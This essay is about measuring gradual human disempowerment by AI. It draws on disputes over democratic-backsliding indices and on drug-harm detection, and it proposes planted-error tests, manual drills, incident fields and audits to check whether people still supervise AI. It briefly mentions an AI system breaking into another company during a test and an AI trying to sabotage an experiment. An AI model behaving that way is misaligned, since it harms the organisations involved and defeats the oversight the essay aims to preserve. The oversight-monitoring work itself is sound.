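An elected government might give a friendly company the main television licence one year, change who appoints judges the next, and cut the election commission's budget the year after. Parliament might approve every step. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg tracks such changes by asking experts to rate countries year by year.

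*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, by Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues who work on the V-Dem project, explains how the project builds its Electoral Democracy Index. The index runs from 0 to 1 and has five parts. Two of them, the share of citizens who can vote and whether voters choose their officials, are largely matters of record. The other three are freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections. For these, experts answer narrower questions, such as how far the government censors the media, on scales with a written definition for each answer. A statistical model then adjusts for some experts being harsher than others, and gives less weight to those whose ratings move in the opposite direction from their colleagues'.

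V-Dem combines the five parts once by adding and once by multiplying, then averages the two results. Multiplying keeps good scores on four parts from hiding a collapse in the fifth. Suppose a country scores 0.9 on four parts and 0.1 on freedom of expression. If we simplify V-Dem's weights by making them equal, the average is 0.74, the product is about 0.07, and the final score is about 0.40.

If all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time, the country's score would fall even if nothing there had changed. Knutsen and colleagues accept that the model probably couldn't correct for this, which is a weakness when measuring any slow trend.

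### When does a decline count as an episode?

In a 2019 article, Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg used V-Dem's democracy index to identify episodes of autocratisation, which they defined as a substantial loss of democratic qualities in any country, whether or not it began as a democracy. An episode can start when the index drops by at least 0.01 in a year. It continues through pauses of up to four years and ends if the index clearly recovers. It counts only if the total fall reaches 0.1.

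For example, a country might start at 0.80 and fall by 0.03, 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02 over five years. No single year looks alarming, but the total fall is 0.11, so the five years form one episode. The rule lets researchers count and compare declines that have no central event, but they can recognise an episode only once it is well under way. After four years, this country had fallen by 0.09 and didn't yet qualify. With a threshold of 0.12, it wouldn't qualify even after five.

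Lührmann and Lindberg counted 75 episodes of democratic decline since 1994, and elected leaders were responsible for more than two-thirds of them. The typical decline was less than half as large as those before 1994, but they worried that the slow pace could make observers complacent until it was too late. They summarise their results in *Post–Cold War Democratic Declines* (Aydın-Düzgit, Daly and colleagues, 2019), a collection that also includes their critics.

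One critic, Ken Godfrey, doubted that observers had been lulled. Activists and academics knew what was happening in Hungary, and European institutions had noticed worrying signs there as early as 2011, but they didn't stop it. The usual sanctions, he said, depend on watershed moments such as coups and stolen elections. Another critic, Tsveta Petrova, compared Hungary with Poland, where the ruling party made changes in two years that had taken close to six in Hungary. The opposition remained more vibrant in Poland, which suggests that fast erosion provokes more resistance than slow erosion. Two countries can't establish a general pattern, but if there is one, a slow loss of influence to AI would meet less of the resistance that Jedlička expects.

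### Is democracy declining at all?

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries that were autocratising in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The size of the decline in democracy depends on whether we average by country, by person or by dollar of economic output. The table uses V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which adds courts, civil liberties and checks on the government to the electoral index.

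| How countries are weighted | Peak | Fall from peak to 2025 | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Back to 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Back to 1978 |
| By economic output | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng questioned whether such declines were real. They collected indicators that require little judgment, such as whether the ruling party lost an election, and found hardly any global deterioration over the previous decade. Ruling parties had lost elections at about the same rate since 2000. Between 2000 and 2018, 234 leaders reached their term limits. Sixty tried to stay and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed, because governments had jailed more journalists but fewer had been murdered.

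Little and Meng offered two explanations for the gap between these indicators and the expert ratings. Experts might have become gloomier after reading so much about threats to democracy, or leaders might have switched to subtler methods that are harder to count. They thought expert bias probably explained at least some of the gap, because leaders weren't winning elections more often, as they argued would happen if leaders were getting better at subtle manipulation.

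Knutsen and colleagues replied that the objective indicators set too low a bar. One of them, for competition in legislative elections, has seven levels, and the lowest five all describe countries where the opposition holds no seats. A government could therefore make its elections much less fair without dropping a level. The data also had gaps, with 43% of the yearly country records missing at least a quarter of the indicators. And a measure can be objective but useless. Everyone could agree on which countries have "democratic" in their names, for example, but counting those countries as democracies would include North Korea. In its reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Freedom House, which also rates countries, likewise attributed the disagreement to the range of indicators.

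Knutsen and colleagues then looked for the suspected bias by checking whether V-Dem's experts, who can revise their old ratings, had begun to mark down earlier years. Fewer than 1.4% had changed any given rating, and the changes didn't lean towards pessimism. Helmke and Rau, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, also found no sign of the bias in 19 rounds of surveys about American democracy, but said they couldn't test for it directly.

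Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, ran an experiment with 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88% of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide. About half of the experts, chosen at random, answered a question about the world before rating their own country. On a scale from 0 (large decline) to 1 (large improvement), they rated their own country's trend at 0.31 on average and the others rated it at 0.35, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The same prompt did make experts more pessimistic about local restaurants, by a statistically significant 0.08. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their views of the world separate from their views of their own country's democracy.

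This is less reassuring than it seems. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on democracy ratings ran from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so the effect could be as large as the one on restaurants. One survey question is also a much weaker influence than years of bad news.

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to avoid the bias that could arise if experts rated democracy lower because they expected it to decline. They trained a statistical model on data from before 2000, when experts had little reason to expect a global decline, to predict expert ratings from 26 observable facts such as vote shares and changes of government. They then used the model to predict what later ratings should have been. V-Dem's actual average peaked at 0.531 in 2012 and fell by 0.037 over the next ten years, while the predicted average rose until 2017 and then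 fell by only 0.011. This suggests that any decline was later and smaller than the experts' ratings showed. But the method assumes that the link between observable facts and democracy stayed the same, so it would miss leaders who learned to weaken democracy without changing those facts.

Little and Meng replied in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that none of their critics disputed their main finding, that electoral competition had held steady. They also reasonably asked why leaders weren't staying in power longer if they had weakened people's rights. The effect on elections may come later. For the United States, Nord and colleagues report that V-Dem's measure of the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, while the electoral measures stayed stable. If those ratings are right, election results alone would not have shown the change.

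The dispute is a warning for anyone monitoring gradual disempowerment, because competent researchers studying the same countries over the same years disagreed about whether a substantial decline was happening. A similar disagreement could easily arise over the city council that has AI draw up its budget. Official records would show that the councillors had kept all their powers. Experts who interviewed them might judge that their control was slipping, and critics could reply that media coverage of AI had biased the experts.

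### What event data add

When indices disagree, researchers can compare them with what happened in a particular country. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that sorts 5,979 events in 143 countries into signs of erosion, events that often precede it, resistance to it, and events that destabilise autocracies. In Turkey, V-Dem's score fell sharply after 2012, while Little and Meng's objective index barely moved. The dataset shows surges of events in 2013, when the government violently suppressed protests, and in 2016, when it responded to a failed coup with mass arrests. Neither would necessarily change an indicator such as whether opposition parties are legal, so Baron and colleagues think the objective index understated Turkey's decline.

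Little and Meng had used an earlier version of the same dataset to argue the opposite. The number of events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018, a far steeper change than even the expert ratings showed, so they inferred that the media were covering such events more intensively. Both interpretations are reasonable. Events can show what happened in Turkey, but a rising worldwide count might reflect either more erosion or more reporting, as with AI incident counts that lack a denominator. The dataset also gives a successful coup the same weight as a crackdown on one protest.

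International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, publishes reports of individual events alongside its annual democracy indices. Its *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2025) explains that analysts review news and expert reports on 173 countries every month. They describe each important event, link it to one or more of 29 aspects of democracy, and rate its effect on a five-point scale from exceptionally negative to exceptionally positive. The indices use the same 29 aspects, so a reader who sees a score fall can look up events that may explain it.

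An event normally qualifies only if it has changed the situation enough that the country's index scores will very likely change. Analysts can also mark an event as one "to watch" if they expect it to have a significant effect within a year. For example, they included a Swedish law that increased penalties for crimes against journalists, but left out the arrest of a Malagasy official on suspicion of soliciting a bribe because the charge was unproven.

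Analysts leave out many politically significant events because those events continue the status quo. If investigators uncover a problem that has existed for years, the analysts add it to the country's background profile instead of reporting a new event. They would therefore leave out the council's fifteenth renewal of its software contract, and only the annual index might reflect the loss of skill. Since analysts choose events partly by their likely effect on the index, agreement between the recorded events and the index doesn't independently confirm a decline.

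### Why doctors noticed thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. In late 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz raised the alarm about birth defects, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug in Germany. A few weeks after Lenz's warning, the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20% of the babies he had seen whose mothers took the drug had severe abnormalities, compared with about 1.5% of babies in general.

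Many of the children had phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow close to the trunk. The condition was so rare that most doctors had never seen a case, so two or three in one hospital needed an explanation. The damage was also visible at birth, only months after the mother had taken the drug.

A case-control study supported the suspicion. Such studies start with people who have been harmed and look back at what they were exposed to. Of 46 mothers of affected babies, 41 had taken thalidomide between the fourth and ninth weeks of pregnancy, compared with none of the 300 mothers of healthy babies. Even with such a distinctive injury, doctors took about four years to identify the cause, and the drug harmed roughly 10,000 children.

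### Why rofecoxib needed trials

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among older people, who often take painkillers for arthritis. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient had a heart attack would have had little reason to suspect Vioxx.

The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a randomised trial published in 2000 that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Over about nine months, 0.4% of those on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. But nobody in the trial took a placebo, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation.

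A cohort study follows groups with different exposures and counts what happens to them. In a 2002 study of this kind, Wayne Ray and colleagues used records from Tennessee's Medicaid programme to compare people who took the painkiller rofecoxib with people who took no painkillers of that type. People on high doses had serious coronary heart disease at 1.7 times the rate of non-users, but the confidence interval, from 0.98 to 2.95, just included 1, which would mean no difference. They found no increase at standard doses.

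In 2004, the APPROVe trial settled whether rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In the trial, 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps took either a standard dose of the drug or a placebo. Those on the drug had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years (equivalent to following 100 people for one year), compared with 0.78 on placebo. The drug nearly doubled the risk, adding 0.72 events per 100 patient-years, and Merck withdrew it.

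David Graham and colleagues published a larger case-control study in 2005, drawn from about 1.4 million patients of the Californian health provider Kaiser Permanente. The odds of serious coronary heart disease were 1.59 times as high for rofecoxib users as for users of a similar drug, celecoxib. Graham's team estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases in the United States. Thalidomide injured far fewer people, but individual doctors could see its effects.

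### Which harms can case reports detect?

Suppose a drug multiplies the risk of an injury by R. If a user then suffers that injury, the probability that the drug caused it is roughly

(R − 1) / R

In the APPROVe trial, R was 1.92, which gives a probability of 48%, so even a doctor who knew the exact risk couldn't have said whether the drug had caused a particular patient's heart attack. A doctor with 100 patients like those in the trial would have seen about 1.5 events a year instead of 0.8, a difference too small to notice. McBride's figures give an R of about 13 and a probability of 92%. For phocomelia alone, the probability would have been close to 100%.

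Case reports can detect a harm if it is rare without the suspected cause, looks distinctive, and follows the cause soon enough for someone to connect the two. If the cause makes a common harm more common, people have to compare its rate in similar groups with and without the exposure. The total amount of harm doesn't determine which method works.

A single coup, like a single case of phocomelia, is enough to raise the alarm. But Little and Meng cite research by the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found that executive takeovers, rather than coups, accounted for about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and about 90% more recently. Lists of dramatic events such as coups have therefore become a worse guide to how democracies fail.

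AI can also cause both kinds of harm. When a system breaks into another company during a test, people know something unusual has happened. But long before AI, bookkeepers failed to get raises and councillors approved budgets they hadn't read, so one more case provides very little evidence about AI's influence, however carefully somebody reports it.

### Where the parallels fail

The rofecoxib studies depended on people who hadn't taken the drug. Gradual disempowerment may have no such comparison group. Suppose AI reduces bookkeepers' bargaining power by 20% at every firm, whether or not the firm uses it. Comparing the two kinds of firm would show no difference, and researchers might wrongly conclude that AI had done no harm. Comparing countries would help only a little, because companies compete across borders.

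Randomly assigning AI to some offices and not others would be a good way to study whether staff lose skills or stop checking its work. But researchers can't randomly assign AI to economies or states, where the structural models predict the largest effects.

Gradual disempowerment also has no agreed baseline. Doctors knew roughly how many heart attacks to expect among people of a given age, and V-Dem's ratings go back to 1789. Nobody measured how much influence councillors had over their budget before AI, when they may already have relied heavily on a few officials. Political scientists disagree about how to define democracy, but most accept that ruling parties should sometimes lose elections, which made Little and Meng's question to their critics a strong one. Gradual disempowerment has no comparable test that everyone accepts.

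Democratic erosion also usually benefits a leader who wants to stay in power, so observers know whom to watch, and the opposition has a strong reason to publicise what the leader does. Gradual disempowerment may have no such leader or opposition, in which case nobody would have much reason to collect the evidence.

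## How could incident and trend monitoring be combined?

If nobody has a natural reason to collect evidence of gradual disempowerment, governments would have to assign a body to do it. That body could track incidents and trends together, because each makes the other easier to interpret. Trend data supply the denominator that incident counts usually lack, and investigators can use them to choose which offices or industries to examine. Investigating an incident can show how a decision went wrong and whether anyone could still have stopped it, which trend data rarely show. International IDEA already combines the two for democracy by linking events to the same 29 aspects that its indices measure.

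### What an incident report should record

Imagine an AI system at a benefits agency misreads a tenancy agreement, and an official approves its advice to stop a woman's housing payments. A typical incident report would describe the error and the harm. To learn about human influence, we would also want to know who noticed the error, how long that took, whether an official could override the system, and whether anyone at the agency could still have calculated the payments by hand.

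The OECD's reporting framework has no field for any of these. Perset and colleagues list 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory field covers how the AI system is related to the incident, and its options include overreliance. Optional fields cover how widely an organisation had deployed the system, how much the system could do without a person, and what anyone did in response. People who submit a report must give their role, but they may not be the ones who noticed the problem. Perset and colleagues expect others to adapt the form, so an authority could add the four missing fields without designing a new form.

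AI developers could keep similar records about their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that when an AI system tries to sabotage an experiment, the developer record how the attempt was detected.

If incident reports record who discovered each incident and how long that took, they could reveal a trend even when the number of incidents stays flat. For example, a country's benefits offices might report 50 incidents every year. In the first year, staff discover 40 of them, usually within a week. Five years later, staff discover 15, while claimants and journalists discover the other 35, often after months. The offices have become much worse at catching their own mistakes.

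The delay between an error and its discovery will look too short for recent years at first, because errors that take two years to surface won't have been counted yet. To compare years fairly, analysts could include only errors found within twelve months of being made.

### Near misses

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries with long experience of incident reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared reporting systems on seven dimensions:

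- what the system is for
- who sends and receives the reports
- what type of incident the reports cover
- how close to harm an event must come
- whether the law requires reports
- who can learn the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards

Wei and Heim suggest that governments and industry bodies consider collecting reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are far more common than harmful events. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

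Near misses are useful for monitoring disempowerment because they are often cases where someone intervened to prevent harm. When an official rejects bad advice from an AI system, she prevents an error and shows that she is still checking what the system recommends.

### A benefits agency with five incidents a year

A hypothetical agency decides 100,000 cases a year. An AI system recommends a decision in each case, and an official approves or overrides it. The agency logs five incidents in the first year and five in the third, so its safety record looks steady. Over the same period, the share of recommendations that officials override falls from 12% to 2%.

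Either the advice has improved or review has become a formality. To find out which, outside researchers plant 200 errors a year. Officials catch 160 in the first year and 60 in the third. Chance could explain a difference of a few percentage points in samples of this size, but not a fall from 80% to 30%.

The test also lets the agency estimate how many real errors got through. If officials override only wrong recommendations, and catch real errors as often as planted ones, then

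wrong recommendations = overrides / catch rate

| | Year one | Year three |
|---|---|---|
| Logged incidents | 5 | 5 |
| Overrides | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Catch rate for planted errors | 80% | 30% |
| Estimated wrong recommendations | 15,000 | about 6,700 |
| Estimated wrong recommendations that officials approved | 3,000 | about 4,700 |

Both explanations are partly right. The system's error rate fell by more than half, but checking declined so much that wrong decisions still rose by more than half. If officials had kept catching 80% of errors, the same 2,000 overrides would have implied only 500 wrong decisions. Managers who looked only at overrides and incidents couldn't have known whether there were 500 wrong decisions or 4,700.

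The estimate depends on the planted errors being about as hard to spot as real ones. A panel could test it by deciding 500 randomly chosen cases again without seeing the AI's advice. If the estimate is right, the panel should find about 23 wrong decisions, compared with two or three if officials had kept checking as well as before.

The five logged incidents are a tiny sample of the errors, but investigating them could show why checking declined. Investigators might learn that managers were so pleased with the system's accuracy that they cut staff and raised each remaining official's quota from 20 cases a week to 50. Retraining the officials then wouldn't help much, because they still wouldn't have enough time to read the files. The investigators might also find a problem that the planted-error test alone would miss, such as an official spotting an error and trying to override the recommendation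 after the payment system had already acted on it.

Real data on AI use can be just as ambiguous as the override rate. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models, including sessions in Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users were less likely to approve each action individually but interrupted the agent more often. Someone who counted only approvals could conclude that these users had stopped supervising the agent, when counting interruptions would suggest the opposite. Neither count shows whether they interrupted at the right moments, which is why tests with known errors are worth running.

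### Practising without the system

The agency also needs to know whether it could manage without the AI. To test this, a randomly chosen team could decide a week's worth of old cases by hand once a year. Using old cases means that no claimant has to wait longer.

Before the agency adopted AI, it had 100 officials who each decided 20 cases a week, or 2,000 in total. It now has 40, who could decide only 800 a week by hand even if they are as skilled as before. If 600 of the weekly cases are urgent because the claimants have no other income, the agency could still decide all of those during a long breakdown. But if the drill shows that each official now manages only 12 cases a week, the agency could decide just 480, and 120 urgent claimants a week would go without a decision.

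The result of a drill also shows how much bargaining power the agency has with its supplier. If the supplier doubled its price, an agency that couldn't handle its urgent cases by hand would probably have to pay, because it couldn't threaten to leave. The agency can therefore learn from a drill that it has lost leverage before it tries to use it.

### Deciding in advance when to act

A common objection to monitoring trends is that they provide no agreed moment to act. When overrides fall from 12% to 11%, nobody wants to stop work, and the next drop will look just as small. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a similar difficulty at AI companies. By June 2026, in the open-source projects it studied, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other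 changes. The paper treats this as a sign of reduced attention, but accepts that no particular value of such a metric shows that people understand too little.

One solution is to choose thresholds before the trend begins and attach a modest response to each. The agency might adopt these:

| What the agency observes | What it does |
|---|---|
| Overrides fall by half within a year | Arranges a planted-error test within a month |
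| Officials catch fewer than 60% of planted errors | Cuts quotas, orders an audit and delegates nothing more until officials pass a new test |
| Staff in a drill can't handle the urgent cases | Hires or retrains until they can |
| An error goes unnoticed for 90 days, or an override fails | Investigates, and looks for the same fault in other offices |

If the override rate had been 12%, 6% and 2% in successive years, the agency would have ordered a test at the end of the second year. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but managers who accept them in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad result. A false alarm would lead only to a test, and the agency would take more expensive measures only if the test showed that officials had stopped catching errors.

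*Comprehension Audits* proposes a stricter version for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they couldn't explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could. Nobody would have to explain a model's behavior beyond what experts already understand.

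The same idea could work at the agency, where auditors would ask officials to explain decisions they had approved. The number of interviews needed depends on how common the problem is. If officials can't explain a share p of decisions, the chance that n random interviews will uncover at least one such decision is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 25% of decisions are unexplained, nine interviews give auditors at least a 90% chance of finding one, but if the rate is 5%, they need 45. Trend data can reduce the number of interviews. If all the unexplained decisions come from a fifth of the offices, an overall rate of 5% means a rate of 25% in those offices. Auditors who can identify those offices from the override figures could therefore do nine interviews instead of 45. They should still choose some cases at random, as *Comprehension Audits* recommends, or they won't be able to tell whether the overall rate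 is changing.

Thresholds also give people a reason to manipulate the indicator. If managers had to keep overrides above 10%, officials could meet the target by rejecting sound advice. Planted errors are harder to game, especially if the researchers also count wrongly rejected advice, but officials may learn to recognise them. Staff who expect an audit could also study the work the night before. *Comprehension Audits* proposes giving staff short notice, and not punishing individuals for poor results so that they have less reason to cheat.

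A deeper objection is that a precise threshold may have little to do with the danger it is meant to limit. In a survey the paper cites, one researcher made this point about red lines for automated AI research. It also applies to the agency, whose officials could catch every planted error while the AI decided which claimants to investigate for fraud, if nobody had thought to test that function. Passing the tests would show only that people had kept control of the functions they tested.

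Planted errors would be easier to staff than audits. Two hundred planted cases add only 0.2% to the agency's workload, and preparing them would take one person about five weeks if each took an hour. Audits need experts who know the work well, and such people are scarce at AI companies. The proposal in *Comprehension Audits* is also untested, so nobody knows how often a competent team would fail or whether two auditors would give it the same grade.

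### Who should collect the data?

Wei and Heim found that a reporting system rarely both helps people learn from mistakes and holds somebody accountable for them, because people who expect a fine are less likely to report. The agency's officials might admit to a researcher that they no longer read the files, but not to somebody who could dismiss them. One body with no power to punish could therefore collect reports of near misses and drill results, while a regulator handled serious harm.

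American aviation works roughly this way. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs a voluntary reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator can't use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions. NASA has received over two million reports since 1975. The railways copied the system, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim think AI companies may be just as reluctant, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models. Some aviation programmes also rely on trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

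Compulsory reporting avoids this problem but depends on clear definitions. Some American states once exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report thefts that included the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

A vague definition of "override" could cause similar trouble. If an official tells the AI that it has overlooked a document and the AI revises its advice, she has changed the outcome without pressing "reject". A supplier that counted only rejections would report a fall in overrides as more officials corrected the AI this way. The agency should write the definition itself and keep its own logs. Otherwise, the supplier will control the evidence about whether people still supervise its system.

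This is already a problem with AI companies' data about their own work. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how often people intervene when AI agents do research, but each company collects its own data, and outsiders can't easily check it. Outside auditors would help, though they may hesitate to criticise a company that pays them or grants them access. *Comprehension Audits* suggests that the strongest safeguard would be compulsory audits by firms the company doesn't choose.

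More detailed monitoring also threatens privacy. Chan and colleagues propose software that would classify what researchers do on their screens, to measure how much time they spend reviewing AI's work. They acknowledge that employees may object. The benefits agency could limit the intrusion by publishing results by office rather than by individual, although people in very small offices would still be easy to identify.

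Chan and colleagues recommend that governments protect commercial secrets by collecting some measures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals are safer to publish but can hide the worst cases. If four companies' reviewers keep catching 80% of planted errors while a fifth company's catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, the average falls only to 68%. A regulator would need to see each company's result even if the public saw only the average.

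A single reporting system would miss some incidents. Researchers estimated that official systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, but Wei and Heim note that at least ten other systems contributed reports alongside the main one. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend combining compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from people who work with AI, and reports from the public. They also want an independent board to investigate the causes of significant incidents.

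Incident reports must share a common format, because inconsistent data can't be added up. Reporting rules easily become fragmented. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. If every benefits office had its own definition of overriding an AI decision, a national override rate would mean very little.

### Does any government already require this?

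Existing reporting rules mostly cover incidents. In November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with compulsory incident reporting specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. China requires companies to report illegal content and to let users report problems. The EU's rules cover serious incidents, while California's cover certain safety and security incidents and create a hotline for the public. None of these rules would produce regular data on how much people delegate to AI or how often they overrule it.

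Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. Because this requirement applies to the design, a system could comply even if nobody was checking its advice three years after an office bought it.

More recent rules in New York and Illinois, and the European Commission's code of practice, have led AI companies to adopt more formal safety procedures. *Comprehension Audits*, which cites all three, identifies no published scheme for the most advanced AI that makes further development depend on evidence that people understand the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has promised tests of human understanding or proposed limits that would apply if its automation figures rose too far.

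Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the report as the first of many. Most of the trends concern what AI can do and how well its safeguards work. The section closest to delegation covers the use of AI for political information and emotional support, and the early use of AI agents in fields such as finance.

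In May 2026 AISI also announced a report on how AI oversight works today and how it could degrade. A single report can't show a trend, but it could serve as a baseline if the institute repeated the same measurements every year.

The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses comes closer to a regular official series on delegation to AI. It records whether a firm uses AI, but not whether anyone checks the results. The Bureau could add a question about how often staff reject AI's recommendations, but many firms wouldn't know the answer unless they had kept logs.

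Governments could begin with their own offices, where they already employ the staff and can use contracts to require suppliers to provide access to the logs. They could run the first planted-error tests and drills while many officials still remember how to do the work by hand, so that later results can be compared with a baseline.
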